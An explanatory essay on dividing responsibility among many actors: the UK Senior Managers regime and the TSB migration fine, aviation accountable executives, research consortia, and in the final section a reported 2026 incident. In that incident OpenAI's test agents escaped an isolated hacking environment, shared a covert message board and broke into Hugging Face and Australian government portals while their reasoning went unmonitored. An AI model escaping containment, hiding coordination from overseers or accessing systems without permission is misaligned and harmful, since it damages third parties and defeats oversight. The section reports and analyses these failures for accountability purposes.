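The regime followed the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided accountability "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The commission thought that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. It runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which deals mainly with how firms treat customers.

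Under the previous system, the Approved Persons Regime, regulators vetted so many people that they had less time for the ones who made the key decisions. Vetting also showed only that someone was fit for a job, not what they would have to answer for if things went wrong. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, describes the new regime as a shift from collective responsibility towards individual accountability. It has five main parts:

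1. Prescribed responsibilities. The rules list duties that a firm must assign to its senior managers, such as overseeing outsourcing or protecting whistleblowers.
2. A written statement. Each senior manager has a document setting out what he or she is responsible for.
3. A map of the whole firm. The firm combines this information with its reporting lines, so that a duty without an owner should be easy to spot.
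4. Prior approval. A regulator has to approve senior managers before they start.
5. Reasonable steps. Senior managers must do what someone in their position could reasonably be expected to do to keep their area within the rules.

The firm itself must certify every year that staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs if they could do serious harm. Basic rules of conduct apply to almost everyone.

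The fifth part gives the regime its force. A senior manager can delegate work but has to delegate it sensibly and check on it, and does not have to guarantee that nothing will go wrong. Under a 2013 law, managers would have had to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped this requirement before the regime began, so the regulator now has to prove that they did not. It is fair to make a regulator prove fault before it punishes someone, even though engineers should not have to prove danger to delay a launch. Punishing a person who did nothing wrong is worse than losing time and money to an unnecessary delay.

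### TSB's failed computer migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a version of Sabadell's system. TSB hired Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, to build and run the new system. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, which had no direct contracts with TSB for the work.

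According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for designing and managing the migration and for the bank's relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause "operational instability". His role included supervising SABIS's Spanish company, where he had been chief executive before joining TSB.

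TSB planned to migrate in November 2017 but was not ready, and Abarca was instrumental in postponing the migration. The bank had already moved a few services, including its mobile app and cash machines, and had problems with each. In October 2017, Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the faults and that recovery had been too slow. That month, the board also heard that TSB still did not understand its exposure to SABIS's suppliers. TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

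The last checks took place in April 2018:

- On 4 April, SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready.
- On 5 April, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident, although some tests were unfinished. Three of the four suppliers had replied.
- On 10 April, the fourth supplier replied. The board met the same day to decide whether to give up its option of running a copy of Lloyds' system instead.
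- On 17 April, SABIS's remaining tests finished, and Abarca attested that SABIS was prepared.
- On 18 April, the board considered a 972-page memo recommending the migration.
- Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April, TSB moved to the new system.

All but one of the confirmations came with caveats about unfinished tasks or tests. Abarca knew that work was outstanding, but he did not ask for an updated confirmation before the board decided. He also did not check whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told it. The board never received SABIS's letter. It relied on one paragraph from Abarca, which omitted the caveats and ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

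The customers' data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, along with technology in the branches. Going back to Lloyds' system was practically impossible. The failures affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve them fully. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* reports that the bank paid £32.7 million in redress. The two regulators fined TSB a further £48.65 million in December 2022.

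In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, about five and a half weeks' pay. It calculated the fine as 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, less 30% because he had agreed to settle. The PRA found that he had relied too heavily on SABIS's assurances, and that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

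The decision seems fair. Abarca had 13 days between SABIS's letter and the board's decision, and asking for a fresh confirmation and the evidence behind it would have taken little effort. The case also shows how a named duty can help with the problem of many hands. With 85 suppliers, several committees and consultants who wrote more than 40 reports, everyone could have blamed someone else, but the regulator could start with the person whose job was to make sure that SABIS was ready.

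But naming Abarca did not prevent the failure, and it may have made others less careful. TSB's executives signed identical attestations for their own departments, except that Abarca's had the extra paragraph about SABIS. If one person vouches for a supplier, the others have less reason to ask to see the supplier's letter. The notice does not show that the executives reasoned this way, but if they did, the problem was the same as when two inspectors each rely on the other.

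### One accountable manager in aviation

British banks have many accountable executives, each responsible for a different area. Aviation rules instead make one person at the top accountable, chosen for their control over the organization's resources. Annex 19, the international standard from the International Civil Aviation Organization (the United Nations agency for aviation), requires each airline, maintenance company or other organization it covers to identify one accountable executive for its safety management system. This system is the organization's set of procedures for finding hazards and reducing risks. The executive stays accountable whatever other jobs he or she has.

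European and American rules are more specific about power:

- Part-145, the European Union's rules for aircraft maintenance companies, requires an accountable manager with the corporate authority to ensure that the company can finance all the maintenance its customers require and carry it out to the required standard. The accountable manager signs a commitment that the company will follow its own manual. If this person is not the chief executive, the chief executive has to countersign.
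- Under Part 5 of the US aviation regulations, the accountable executive must have final authority over the operations, control the money and staff they need, and keep ultimate responsibility for their safety performance.

Suppose a maintenance company is short of mechanics, and its safety manager finds that some are working double shifts. The safety manager may not have the power to hire more, but the accountable manager does, and so cannot say that someone else set the budget. Naming an accountable manager thus addresses a problem Dennis Thompson observed, that the people who know about a defect often lack the power to fix it.

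An accountable executive needs information as well as control. The head of a large airline cannot follow every repair, and European guidance does not expect the accountable manager to be a technical expert. The American rules therefore require other managers to report regularly to the accountable executive. They also require a confidential system through which employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal. Annex 19 and the American rules make organizations specify which managers may accept which risks, so the accountable executive is not the only person named.

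It is hard to tell how much the accountable manager contributes to safety. Flying with a major airline is very safe, but licensed pilots, independent accident investigations and decades of improvements in aircraft also contribute to that. The American rule did not cover aircraft manufacturers until 2024, when the FAA extended it to companies such as Boeing, so the earlier 737 MAX crashes are not evidence that it failed. The crashes also do not show that the rule would have helped, since Boeing already had a chief executive who controlled its money and staff.

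### Has conduct changed, or only paperwork?

The most detailed official evidence on the British regime is the PRA's evaluation from 2020. The table separates its results by what they measure.

| Source of evidence | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of banks and insurers | 97% had made the regime part of their ordinary practices, at least to some degree | Procedures |
| Survey of senior managers | 94% thought it had changed behaviour in the industry for the better | Opinions of the people it regulates |
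| Survey of PRA supervisors | About 70% found that it helped them hold individuals to account | Opinions of the people who enforce it |
| Banking Standards Board surveys of bank employees | 66% agreed in 2019 that senior leaders take responsibility, up from 58% in 2016 | Employees' opinions of their leaders' conduct |
| Cuts to bonuses, 2014 to 2018 | Firms made cuts after nearly 400 incidents, with no clear additional effect from the regime | Employers' conduct |
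| Reports of discipline for breaking conduct rules, to October 2020 | 16 reports about senior managers in about four and a half years | Employers' conduct |

The favourable results are mostly opinions. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the survey covered only about 120 of the 1,500 firms that the PRA regulated. A sample of 120 can be large enough if it is representative and the answers are honest. Dishonest answers are the bigger worry, because a bank has little reason to tell its regulator that the regulator's reform has failed. The PRA advised some caution for this reason.

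The Banking Standards Board's surveys are better evidence because they were independent and asked employees about their bosses. An increase of eight percentage points is encouraging, but the surveys were covering a wider mix of banks over time. They also had no comparison group to separate the regime's effect from other changes affecting banks between 2016 and 2019. The regime reached banks in 2016, all insurers by the end of 2018 and most other financial firms in December 2019. The PRA's evaluation did not use this staggered introduction to compare failures at firms inside and outside the regime.

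Better handovers between senior staff may still have made some firms safer, because warnings are often lost at handovers. Several firms told the PRA that their handovers had improved, but the evaluation did not measure whether firms with better handovers had fewer failures.

The disciplinary figures are difficult to interpret. There were about 7,850 senior management roles under the PRA, so firms reported roughly one disciplinary case a year for every 2,200 roles. Either senior managers behaved very well or their employers seldom disciplined them. The PRA called the number modest but could not say what it should have been. The approval figures are similarly hard to interpret. In the year to September 2020, firms made 1,360 applications and withdrew 98, and the PRA had never formally rejected anyone. The lack of rejections does not show that approval is a formality, because a firm that expects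 a refusal can withdraw its application first.

Between January 2016 and late 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, but most of the cases it concluded involved breaches of the older rules. In 2018, in an early penalty under the new regime, the two regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Staley was fined for something he did himself, which would have been fairly easy to attribute to him under any system. Abarca's case is the better test of the regime because he failed to check other people's work.

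### Australia's regime

Australia introduced the Banking Executive Accountability Regime for its largest banks in July 2018 and for smaller ones a year later. The Financial Accountability Regime replaced it for banks in March 2024 and has covered insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Firms must register their accountable executives with the regulators. Unlike British regulators, the Australian regulators do not vet these executives in advance. Large firms also prepare statements and maps of responsibility.

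The Australian regime relies more on pay. Firms must hold back at least 40% of an executive's bonus, usually for four years, and reduce it if the executive fails in their duties. Regulators can also disqualify executives, but parliament did not create a fine for executives who simply breach their own duties under the regime. Cutting a bonus can be much faster than a regulator's investigation. Abarca, for example, was fined five years after TSB's migration. But the executive's own employer decides whether to cut the bonus, and it may prefer not to admit publicly that something went wrong.

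In 2019 Australia's financial-crime agency accused Westpac, one of the country's largest banks, of more than 23 million breaches of money-laundering law. In the first major test of the accountability regime, the banking regulator investigated whether the bank or its executives had broken the regime's rules, and closed the investigation in 2021 without finding a breach. Much of the conduct took place before the regime began, so the result is weak evidence of how well it works.

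Elizabeth Sheedy and Dominic Canestrari-Soh interviewed people in the industry for *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (2023) and reported signs that executives had become more diligent about risk. Interviewees can describe changes that a count of penalties would miss, such as an executive asking harder questions. But this evidence again comes mostly from people inside the industry, so it does not show that banks failed less often.

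### Objections to naming executives

Managers who fear a fine have a reason to document everything they do. Some of this documentation is useful, because investigators need a record of what a manager asked and what the engineers answered. But managers may produce the record without checking whether the answers are right. TSB had a grid of assurance questions, a virtual data room full of evidence and a signed attestation from every department, but none of these required anyone to test whether SABIS's confidence was justified. Regulators can reduce the problem by judging managers on what they found out rather than how much they filed, as the PRA did with Abarca.

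Fear can also make managers reluctant to hear bad news. An engineer's e-mail about a failed test may later show that the manager knew of the danger, so the manager may hint that such matters are better discussed by phone. Under the reasonable-steps rule, avoiding bad news is itself a failure, but it is hard to prove. The American aviation rules deal with this better because they make an executive accountable and also protect employees who report hazards.

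A firm could also choose its scapegoat in advance by giving a difficult risk to an executive with an impressive title, a small budget and no power to delay a project. If the project fails, the statement of responsibilities will name that executive, who becomes a moral crumple zone. The British regime offers some protection, since regulators have to consider what the manager could reasonably have done, and a firm's map should show who controlled the money. Aviation has a stronger safeguard, because it requires the accountable person to control the resources. Abarca does not fit the description of a powerless executive well, because he ran the migration and had already helped to postpone it once.

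Personal liability may also discourage good candidates. In 2020 most firms told the PRA that the regime had not stopped them from recruiting people with the skills they needed, although some had difficulty with candidates from technology companies, whom banks need to run projects like TSB's. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several firms said the regime deters candidates from abroad, particularly from the United States. They also blamed slow approvals and rules that delay bonuses. Neither regulators nor firms have published figures that separate these causes. Some deterrence may be desirable if it discourages people who do not intend to check what they sign.

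Finally, critics can point to how few executives regulators have punished. If executives think a fine is unlikely, the duty may not change what they do. The PRA responds that the regime is mainly a tool for supervision. When it sets a bank a priority, it asks "which senior manager is on the hook" to deliver it. This is reasonable, because asking before a failure can do more good than a fine five years later. But the benefit of this kind of supervision is hard to measure, and the question would be much less effective if everyone knew that a bad answer had no consequences.

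### Cutting the regime back

In July 2025 the British government and the two regulators proposed to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability. They wanted to cut costs and support economic growth. Most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) reports that improvements to regulatory reporting were due to follow in July. These changes were modest. For example, the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) extended the validity of a criminal-record check from three months to six.

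The larger changes need an act of parliament. The government introduced a bill in May 2026, and on 22 October the regulators published proposals for using the powers it would give them. They would:

- abolish the annual certification of staff below the senior managers
- let firms notify the FCA of some appointments, such as the head of internal audit and the chair of the risk committee, without waiting for approval
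- remove nine of the prescribed responsibilities
- stop requiring firms to submit revised statements and maps, although firms would have to keep them up to date internally

Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports the FCA's estimate that annual compliance costs of £434.5 million would fall by about 53%. The consultation closes in January 2027, and the regulators hope to change their rules later that year.

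The case for ending certification is fairly strong. Large firms told HM Treasury they carried out thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. Most of the 58 responses came from firms and trade bodies, which have an interest in lower costs. But their complaint is plausible, since a manager who must certify 200 people every year has little time to consider each one. A minority said certification reinforces accountability below the top level. The regulators would keep the basic conduct rules for many of the staff now certified, and the PRA would still require firms to check their integrity.

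The other changes involve more risk. According to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*, lawyers warned that replacing approval with notification could let unsuitable people into senior roles. Firms would still have to vet them, but a firm under pressure to fill a post is a less independent judge than a regulator. Supervisors would also find it harder to notice a badly divided duty if they no longer routinely received the latest map. The regulators accept that lighter rules may increase risk in some areas, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026).

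The FCA also proposes to abolish the function that Abarca held. This function, "Other Overall Responsibility" (SMF18), covers executives who run an important area but have no other senior management function. The regulators think firms have overused it as a catch-all. Firms would have to transfer its responsibilities to other senior managers, according to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026). Fewer names can make a responsibilities map clearer, and a bank's technology already falls under a separate chief operations function. But if the duty to check a supplier moves up to an executive with 20 other duties, that executive may know less about the supplier than Abarca did.

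### Why there is no senior manager for AI

In 2022 the Bank of England and the FCA asked whether the regime needed a dedicated responsibility for AI. Most respondents thought the existing structure was adequate, and the regulators did not create one. The PRA had said in 2020 that it saw advantages in using existing responsibilities for new risks, so that the list of responsibilities did not keep growing. The FCA said in 2024 that senior managers are already responsible for the use of AI in their own areas.

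There is a good reason to make the executive who runs a business area accountable for the AI used there, rather than a separate head of AI. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, the head of lending knows what a bad decision looks like and can stop using the software. A head of AI might have neither the knowledge nor the power, and the head of lending could then treat the software as someone else's responsibility. The disadvantage is that senior managers may not know how closely they should check a system they do not fully understand. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain what level of assurance it expects from them.

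Responsibility for a shared model is harder to assign. A bank's lending, fraud and customer-service departments may all use a model from the same outside company. Each department head can answer for how their own staff use it, but none of them may be responsible for testing the model itself. Under the present rules, that job would probably belong to the chief operations officer or the executive in charge of outsourcing. After the TSB case, that person would be unwise to rely on a letter from the supplier.

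## How can responsibility be shared out when no one is in charge?

Every department in a bank answers to the same board, so the bank can decide which executive has to check a shared AI model. Universities and companies that work together on a research project usually have no common superior. Each has its own managers, budget and lawyers, so they have to negotiate who does what.

Neelke Doorn's *Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks* (2011) begins with a 1982 accident in Texas that shows how sharing responsibility can go wrong even between two firms. Antenna Engineering had built an antenna for a television tower, and Riggers had to lift it into place. On the last section, microwave baskets got in the way of the lifting cables. Riggers asked to remove them, but Antenna Engineering refused, because it had once allowed this on another job and was liable when the baskets were not reattached properly.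 Riggers then designed its own extension to the lifting lug, without an engineer, and asked Antenna Engineering to review the plan. Antenna Engineering refused again, for fear of liability. The bolts on the extension broke, and the antenna fell and killed five people.

The bolts were half as strong as they should have been, and their manufacturer settled out of court. The other two firms lost no money. But Riggers had underestimated the stress on the bolts by a factor of seven, so even bolts of the proper strength would probably have broken unless Riggers had allowed a very large safety margin. An engineer could have caught that mistake, but none had the job of checking the plan, and the threat of blame gave the firm best able to check it a reason not to.

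### Complete and fair

Doorn worked on a Dutch research programme about such projects. The 3TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology, which ran the programme, described the problem of many hands as a tension between two demands. The distribution of responsibilities should be complete, so that someone is responsible for every moral issue, and fair, so that nobody has to answer for what they could not know or control. Either demand is easy to meet alone. A consortium could assign every awkward issue to some partner, regardless of what that partner could know or control, or it could assign only the issues that somebody fully understands and ignore the rest.

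One of the programme's cases was a new sewage reactor from Delft University of Technology. Its dense sludge granules sink quickly, so a treatment plant needs less land. The university, an engineering consultancy and a local water board were scaling it up from a three-litre laboratory reactor to a pilot plant 500 times larger. Ibo van de Poel and Sjoerd Zwart, who studied the project as it progressed, noticed that the treated water might contain unwanted substances that the law did not yet limit. The first three rows of the table are illustrative, and the last is the gap they found.

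| Issue | University | Consultancy | Water board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the process work in the laboratory? | Responsible | | |
| Is the pilot plant well designed? | | Responsible | |
| Does the treated water meet the legal limits? | | | Responsible |
| Does it contain harmful substances that the law does not limit? | Left it to another phase | Did not take it up | Left it to the researchers |

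The partners thought the risk was negligible because the biology resembled that of an ordinary treatment plant. When van de Poel and Zwart asked who was responsible, some named the laboratory researchers, some the operators of the pilot plant and some the eventual users. Others said nobody was, because people have to learn to live with the risks of new technology.

Anyone could fill the gap by writing a name in the last row. But the university, which understands the bacteria, will not run the finished plants, and a water board that does run them may not know what to look for. If the partners choose the water board and the water contains a poison that only a microbiologist would have suspected, it would be unfair to blame the board, even though the table was complete.

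The conflict is smaller if the partners separate the task of investigating from blame for what they find. It is unfair to blame a water board for a poison it could not have foreseen, but fair to ask it to commission tests if someone pays for them. The consultancy and the university did something similar in the sewage project when they applied for extra money after the study to investigate the substances. Partners can still disagree in good faith about who should spend the time and money.

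### Agreeing on a procedure

Doorn (2010) argued in *A procedural approach to distributing responsibilities in R&D networks* that partners do not need to agree on when a person is responsible if they can agree on a procedure for deciding it. One engineer may think she is responsible only for the tasks in her contract, while a colleague may think he is responsible for any good result he is well placed to bring about. A majority vote would impose one of these views on the person who holds the other. The partners must still mean the same thing by "responsible", or they will misunderstand each other. In Doorn's studies it meant having the task of seeing to something, which is only one of the word's senses.

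She took the procedure from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked how citizens with different moral and religious outlooks could accept the same basic institutions. She used two of his ideas:

- Wide reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's moral views fit together at three levels: judgments about particular cases, general principles, and background theories about morality and the world. People work towards it by moving back and forth between the levels and revising whatever does not fit.
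- An overlapping consensus is an arrangement that people with different outlooks all accept, each for moral reasons of their own.

Suppose an engineer on the sewage project believes that people should answer only for their own work, but also feels that somebody should have tested the water. She can give up the feeling or revise the principle so that partners share a duty to look for risks that no single partner's work covers. If she revises it, she may agree that the university should run the tests because it created the risk. Her colleague may agree because the university has the best equipment. They then have an overlapping consensus on the tests, although they still disagree about responsibility in general.

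In a bargain, by contrast, a company might accept the same duty in return for a larger share of the patents, and try to drop it as soon as its position improved. Van de Poel and Zwart proposed two norms for telling a justified consensus from one that the strongest partner has pushed through. Everyone with a reasonable stake should take part or be represented, and should feel free to raise unwelcome arguments. Participants should also learn to see the other views as legitimate, not just as obstacles to their own plans.

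### The home-monitoring project

Doorn first tried the method on an invented case about a chip factory's polluted waste water. Eight professionals assigned duties before and after a discussion. On one disputed duty, the views of those who argued about it converged more than the views of those who stayed silent. Some participants thought the discussion had mostly clarified what the terms meant.

Doorn's main study followed a project to develop wireless sensors that would monitor people with a chronic lung disease at home. The partners were 12 small and medium-sized companies, several universities, two industrial research institutes and a clinical research centre. Doorn interviewed 13 of their representatives and listed eight issues they thought the project should address. These included how secure the system had to be, who could see the patients' data, and whether patients would be able and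 willing to use the system.

Eight people from the project, all with engineering backgrounds, then took part in a workshop. They typed their comments anonymously on laptops so that junior researchers could disagree with senior ones. Each participant assigned the eight issues to parts of the project, such as software research or clinical experiments. After discussing their differences and the conditions for responsibility, they assigned the issues again.

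The participants used three kinds of argument. Some asked what a fair workload would be, and objected to leaving all the ethics to one group. Some asked who was best equipped for each task, and one of them wanted to build something that worked before paying more attention to ethics. Others argued from the user's point of view, and one wrote, "Where is the customer?" The participants' answers to a questionnaire about their moral outlook matched the kind of argument they used but not how they assigned responsibility, although eight people are too few to establish much of a pattern.

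In the first round, participants spread the issues across the project. In the second, they assigned more of them to project management and the clinical side, and left fewer outside the project. They still did not fully agree. Four of the eight participants most often chose clinical experiments, one was divided between those and management, and one chose software research. Soon after the workshop, the partners met to plan the clinical experiments.

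Doorn regards the convergence as genuine because the discussion was anonymous. But only one of the eight participants came from the clinical centre, so engineers from other organizations had much to gain by agreeing that the work belonged on the clinical side. No patients took part, and participants complained that the project had involved users too little. The discussion therefore fell short of the norm of including everyone with a stake, even though the participants accepted the outcome as fair.

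Doorn also acknowledges that she cannot separate the effect of Rawls's method from the effect of holding a workshop at all. Any well-run meeting about neglected issues might have produced a similar result. This may not matter much to a project manager, since the workshop took only a day and put several issues back on the agenda.

### What if the partners still disagree?

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticized the chapter on this method in van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart's book with an objection often made to Rawls. The objection is that people who disagree about what makes a distribution fair have no particular reason to agree that a given distribution is fair. Their views may not overlap at all, or may not overlap on the question they need to settle.

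The workshop partly answers this, because people with different principles did move towards the same assignments. But the test was easy, because the small companies had deliberately chosen a field in which none had a particular commercial stake, and the participants were assigning tasks, not blame for a death. Doorn expects the method to work less well for controversial research, such as military equipment, or between close competitors. She also accepts that it cannot deal with every kind of many-hands problem. In Philip Pettit's voting paradox, for example, the trouble comes from the decision rule, not from different ideas of responsibility.

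A simpler rule is to give each task to whoever can do it best. The partners don't have to agree on a moral theory, and every task is covered as long as somebody can do it. Doorn compared this approach with asking who would deserve blame and asking whose rights were at risk, and found it the most suitable for engineering because it focuses on results that engineers can still influence. It is a sensible place to start if the partners have time for only one meeting.

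The rule of giving each task to the person best placed to do it can still give the wrong answer. Suppose the university's microbiologist is the best person to test the water from the sewage reactor, but she is also the only one who can explain why its granules sometimes fall apart. If she spends the month on the tests, nobody will solve the granule problem. An outside laboratory might do the tests a little less well but leave her free to work on it. The Notre Dame reviewer made a similar point, that even someone who cares only about consequences would not always follow the rule. It also tends to overload competent people, and partners who notice this have a reason to hide what they can do.

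### Promest and the power to carry out a duty

Assigning a task to the right partner achieves little if that partner depends on others who will not cooperate. In the late 1980s the Netherlands had a large surplus of animal manure and planned to process it in factories. According to Boerenbusiness, a Dutch farming news outlet, the country was supposed to have 6 million tons of processing capacity before 1995 and 20 million in 2000. The first large factory, Promest in Helmond, could process 600,000 tons, so meeting the first target required ten factories of its size. Promest was unprofitable and went bankrupt. Uenk (2023) wrote in *New opportunities for manure processing* that its failure held the industry back for years.

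*Distribution of responsibility in socio-technical networks*, a paper from the same programme as Doorn's studies, used Promest to argue that whether partners can meet their responsibilities depends on how their network organizes power, coordination and control. The industry's main difficulties, which were financing, manure supply and slow permits, illustrate this. A factory can have the duty to process a region's manure but no power to make farmers deliver it. The money, permits and manure also have to arrive in a workable order, which requires coordination. Control means that somebody checks whether each party keeps its promises and can respond if it does not.

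A better division of duties might not have saved Promest, since processing manure may have cost more than anyone was willing to pay. But the home-monitoring project had the same weakness. One participant pointed out that its managers needed a mandate to delegate responsibilities and sometimes did not have one, yet the workshop had just given them more to do. An agreement that assigns a task should therefore also state what money, information and authority go with it, and what happens if another partner fails to deliver.

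### Mapping responsibilities

Researchers working on AI and other safety-critical systems have developed diagrams that make gaps in responsibility easier to see. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Zoe Porter, Philippa Ryan and colleagues analysed the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" by asking who the actor is, which part of an event the sentence refers to, and whether "responsible" concerns a role, a cause, legal liability or moral responsibility. The answers form a network of actors and occurrences. The researchers demonstrated the method on an invented collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one.

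*What's my role?* (2024), by several of the same researchers, focuses on the duties attached to a role. It applies the method to the Uber crash in Tempe and to an AI tool that predicts further illnesses in people with diabetes. One aim was to keep operators from becoming "liability sinks", who absorb the blame for outputs they did not create, much like people in a moral crumple zone. On a map of the Tempe crash, for example, Rafaela Vasquez's duty to watch the road would appear beside Uber's duty to check that its drivers did.

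A map of responsibilities in the sewage project would have shown that no partner was responsible for the unregulated substances, but only if someone had thought to include them. Doorn distinguishes issues that nobody has raised from issues that everyone has noticed but expects someone else to handle. Mapping is much better at exposing the second kind. To find the first kind, a project needs people who ask different questions, such as patients, outside specialists or an ethicist who attends the meetings.

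The method's designers produced all three demonstrations. One was fictitious, and another concerned a crash whose causes investigators had already established. The demonstrations show that a team can draw such a map, but they do not show whether having one reduces accidents. A map also does not determine who should fill a gap, so the partners would still need a procedure like Doorn's or a rule for assigning the task.

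### When the team becomes very large

Some research teams now include hundreds of scientists at many institutions. Wolf, Roehrig and colleagues (2026), in *Filling the Network Gap in Research Ethics*, argue that research ethics has concentrated on individual scientists and small teams, or on the effects of technology on society, and has neglected the network in between. They studied one such network in detail, a US government-funded engineering centre that develops ways to preserve biological material. They sort the issues that networks face into three categories:

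1. Differences between laboratories that get in the way of working together. Two laboratories may finish a joint study and only then discover that they have incompatible rules about who counts as an author.
2. Issues that only the network's leaders can handle, such as its structure, its common policies and which outside organizations it works with.
3. Effects on society, which the network needs people and procedures to anticipate.

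Doorn's consortium had to deal with all three. The second category adds to her account the point that partners with no common superior can still appoint leaders for particular jobs, such as setting rules on sharing data or responding to suspected fraud. Without such leaders, a scientist may be unable to tell whether a distant colleague's results are reliable, and each institution may assume that another is checking.

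The US National Science Foundation requires its engineering research centres to submit several governing documents within 90 days of receiving an award. Wolf and colleagues found that some of these documents touch on ethics, but none directly covers how leaders should ensure responsible conduct across the network. They have developed a survey that leaders can use to identify where laboratories differ on matters such as authorship and sharing data before publication. Much like the first round of voting in Doorn's workshop, the survey brings disagreements into the open before they cause a dispute, but across a large network. They have also written case studies for group discussion.

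Wolf and colleagues present their paper as a call for others to study different networks and find out which measures work. The usual metrics for a team's success are little help here because they cover publications and scientific results, not whether anyone behaved responsibly.

US regulations already try to give one shared duty to a single body. When several American institutions cooperate on a study with human participants, rules revised in 2017 require them to use one ethics review board for the American part. Critics objected that this would sacrifice local review and might weaken accountability. Wolf and colleagues report that institutions have found the change difficult to carry out, and that its effect on the protection of participants remains unclear. A single board leaves little doubt about who has to review the study, but it may know much less than a local board about the patients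 at a distant hospital.

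## Who was responsible when AI laboratories' agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are programs that can carry out a long series of actions without a person approving each one. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could hack, and the tests led to the break-in. Partners in a research project can negotiate over who checks what, but Hugging Face had no say in these tests.

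According to YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026), OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym in which it gave agents 898 real software flaws and asked them to turn each one into a working attack. The test ran in an isolated environment. OpenAI left out some of its products' safeguards to measure everything the models could do. The agents got out and went to Hugging Face to look for answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

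### The warnings before the attack

Most public information about these warnings comes from a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, and a longer technical report, both of which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. In May, agents that OpenAI had intended to work separately began using a shared server as a message board.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training continued |
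| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of the server. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began blocking the routes it knew about |
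| 7 July | | Restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A third alert led investigators to the agents' activity | Stopped ExploitGym and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Told the public |
| 23–29 July | | Shut down the family of models involved, finding one last copy on 29 July |

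OpenAI acknowledges in its blog post that the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know about the message board. But one group of employees had seen an agent use it in late May, and another had traced the 27 June alert to it. Some employees had therefore known about the board for about six weeks without the information reaching the people who needed it, which is a clear example of structural secrecy. The blog post omits the June alert, which appears only in the technical report.

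The two accounts also differ by one word. The technical report concludes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post uses "should have". The blog post's wording is much closer to accepting blame, because it means that the response fell short of a standard, not only that someone had a chance to act.

Nobody was reading the agents' reasoning either. These models write out their reasoning in words, and OpenAI used software to search that text for dangerous behaviour in many training runs, but not in these tests. During the attack, one agent's reasoning included the sentence "This is arguably unauthorized." OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

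Safeguards that make a model refuse to hack would have spoiled the measurement, so there was a good reason to switch them off. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which lets people watch a test without changing what the model can do.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face discovered its own break-in, but Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, learned of one from OpenAI. The company e-mailed the agency in September to say that its agents had accessed non-public data through a Medicare portal in June. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that agents had entered at least five federal and state government websites.

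Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company's response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted the people affected. General Motors' investigators had similarly wanted a full explanation and a remedy before they started a recall. In both cases, the people at risk could have acted on an incomplete warning.

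Kwon's explanation covers only the time after OpenAI learned of the Medicare access. If that was in June, the company kept quiet for about three months, but if it was in September, the main failure was late detection. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the e-mail. When a victim doesn't notice that agents have broken in, the company that runs them may be the only one able to tell it. The Australian government is considering a mandatory reporting scheme, which OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome.

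### What employees had told their leaders

Some OpenAI employees had complained about the company's security practices for years, and had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to five people who spoke to Reuters for *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

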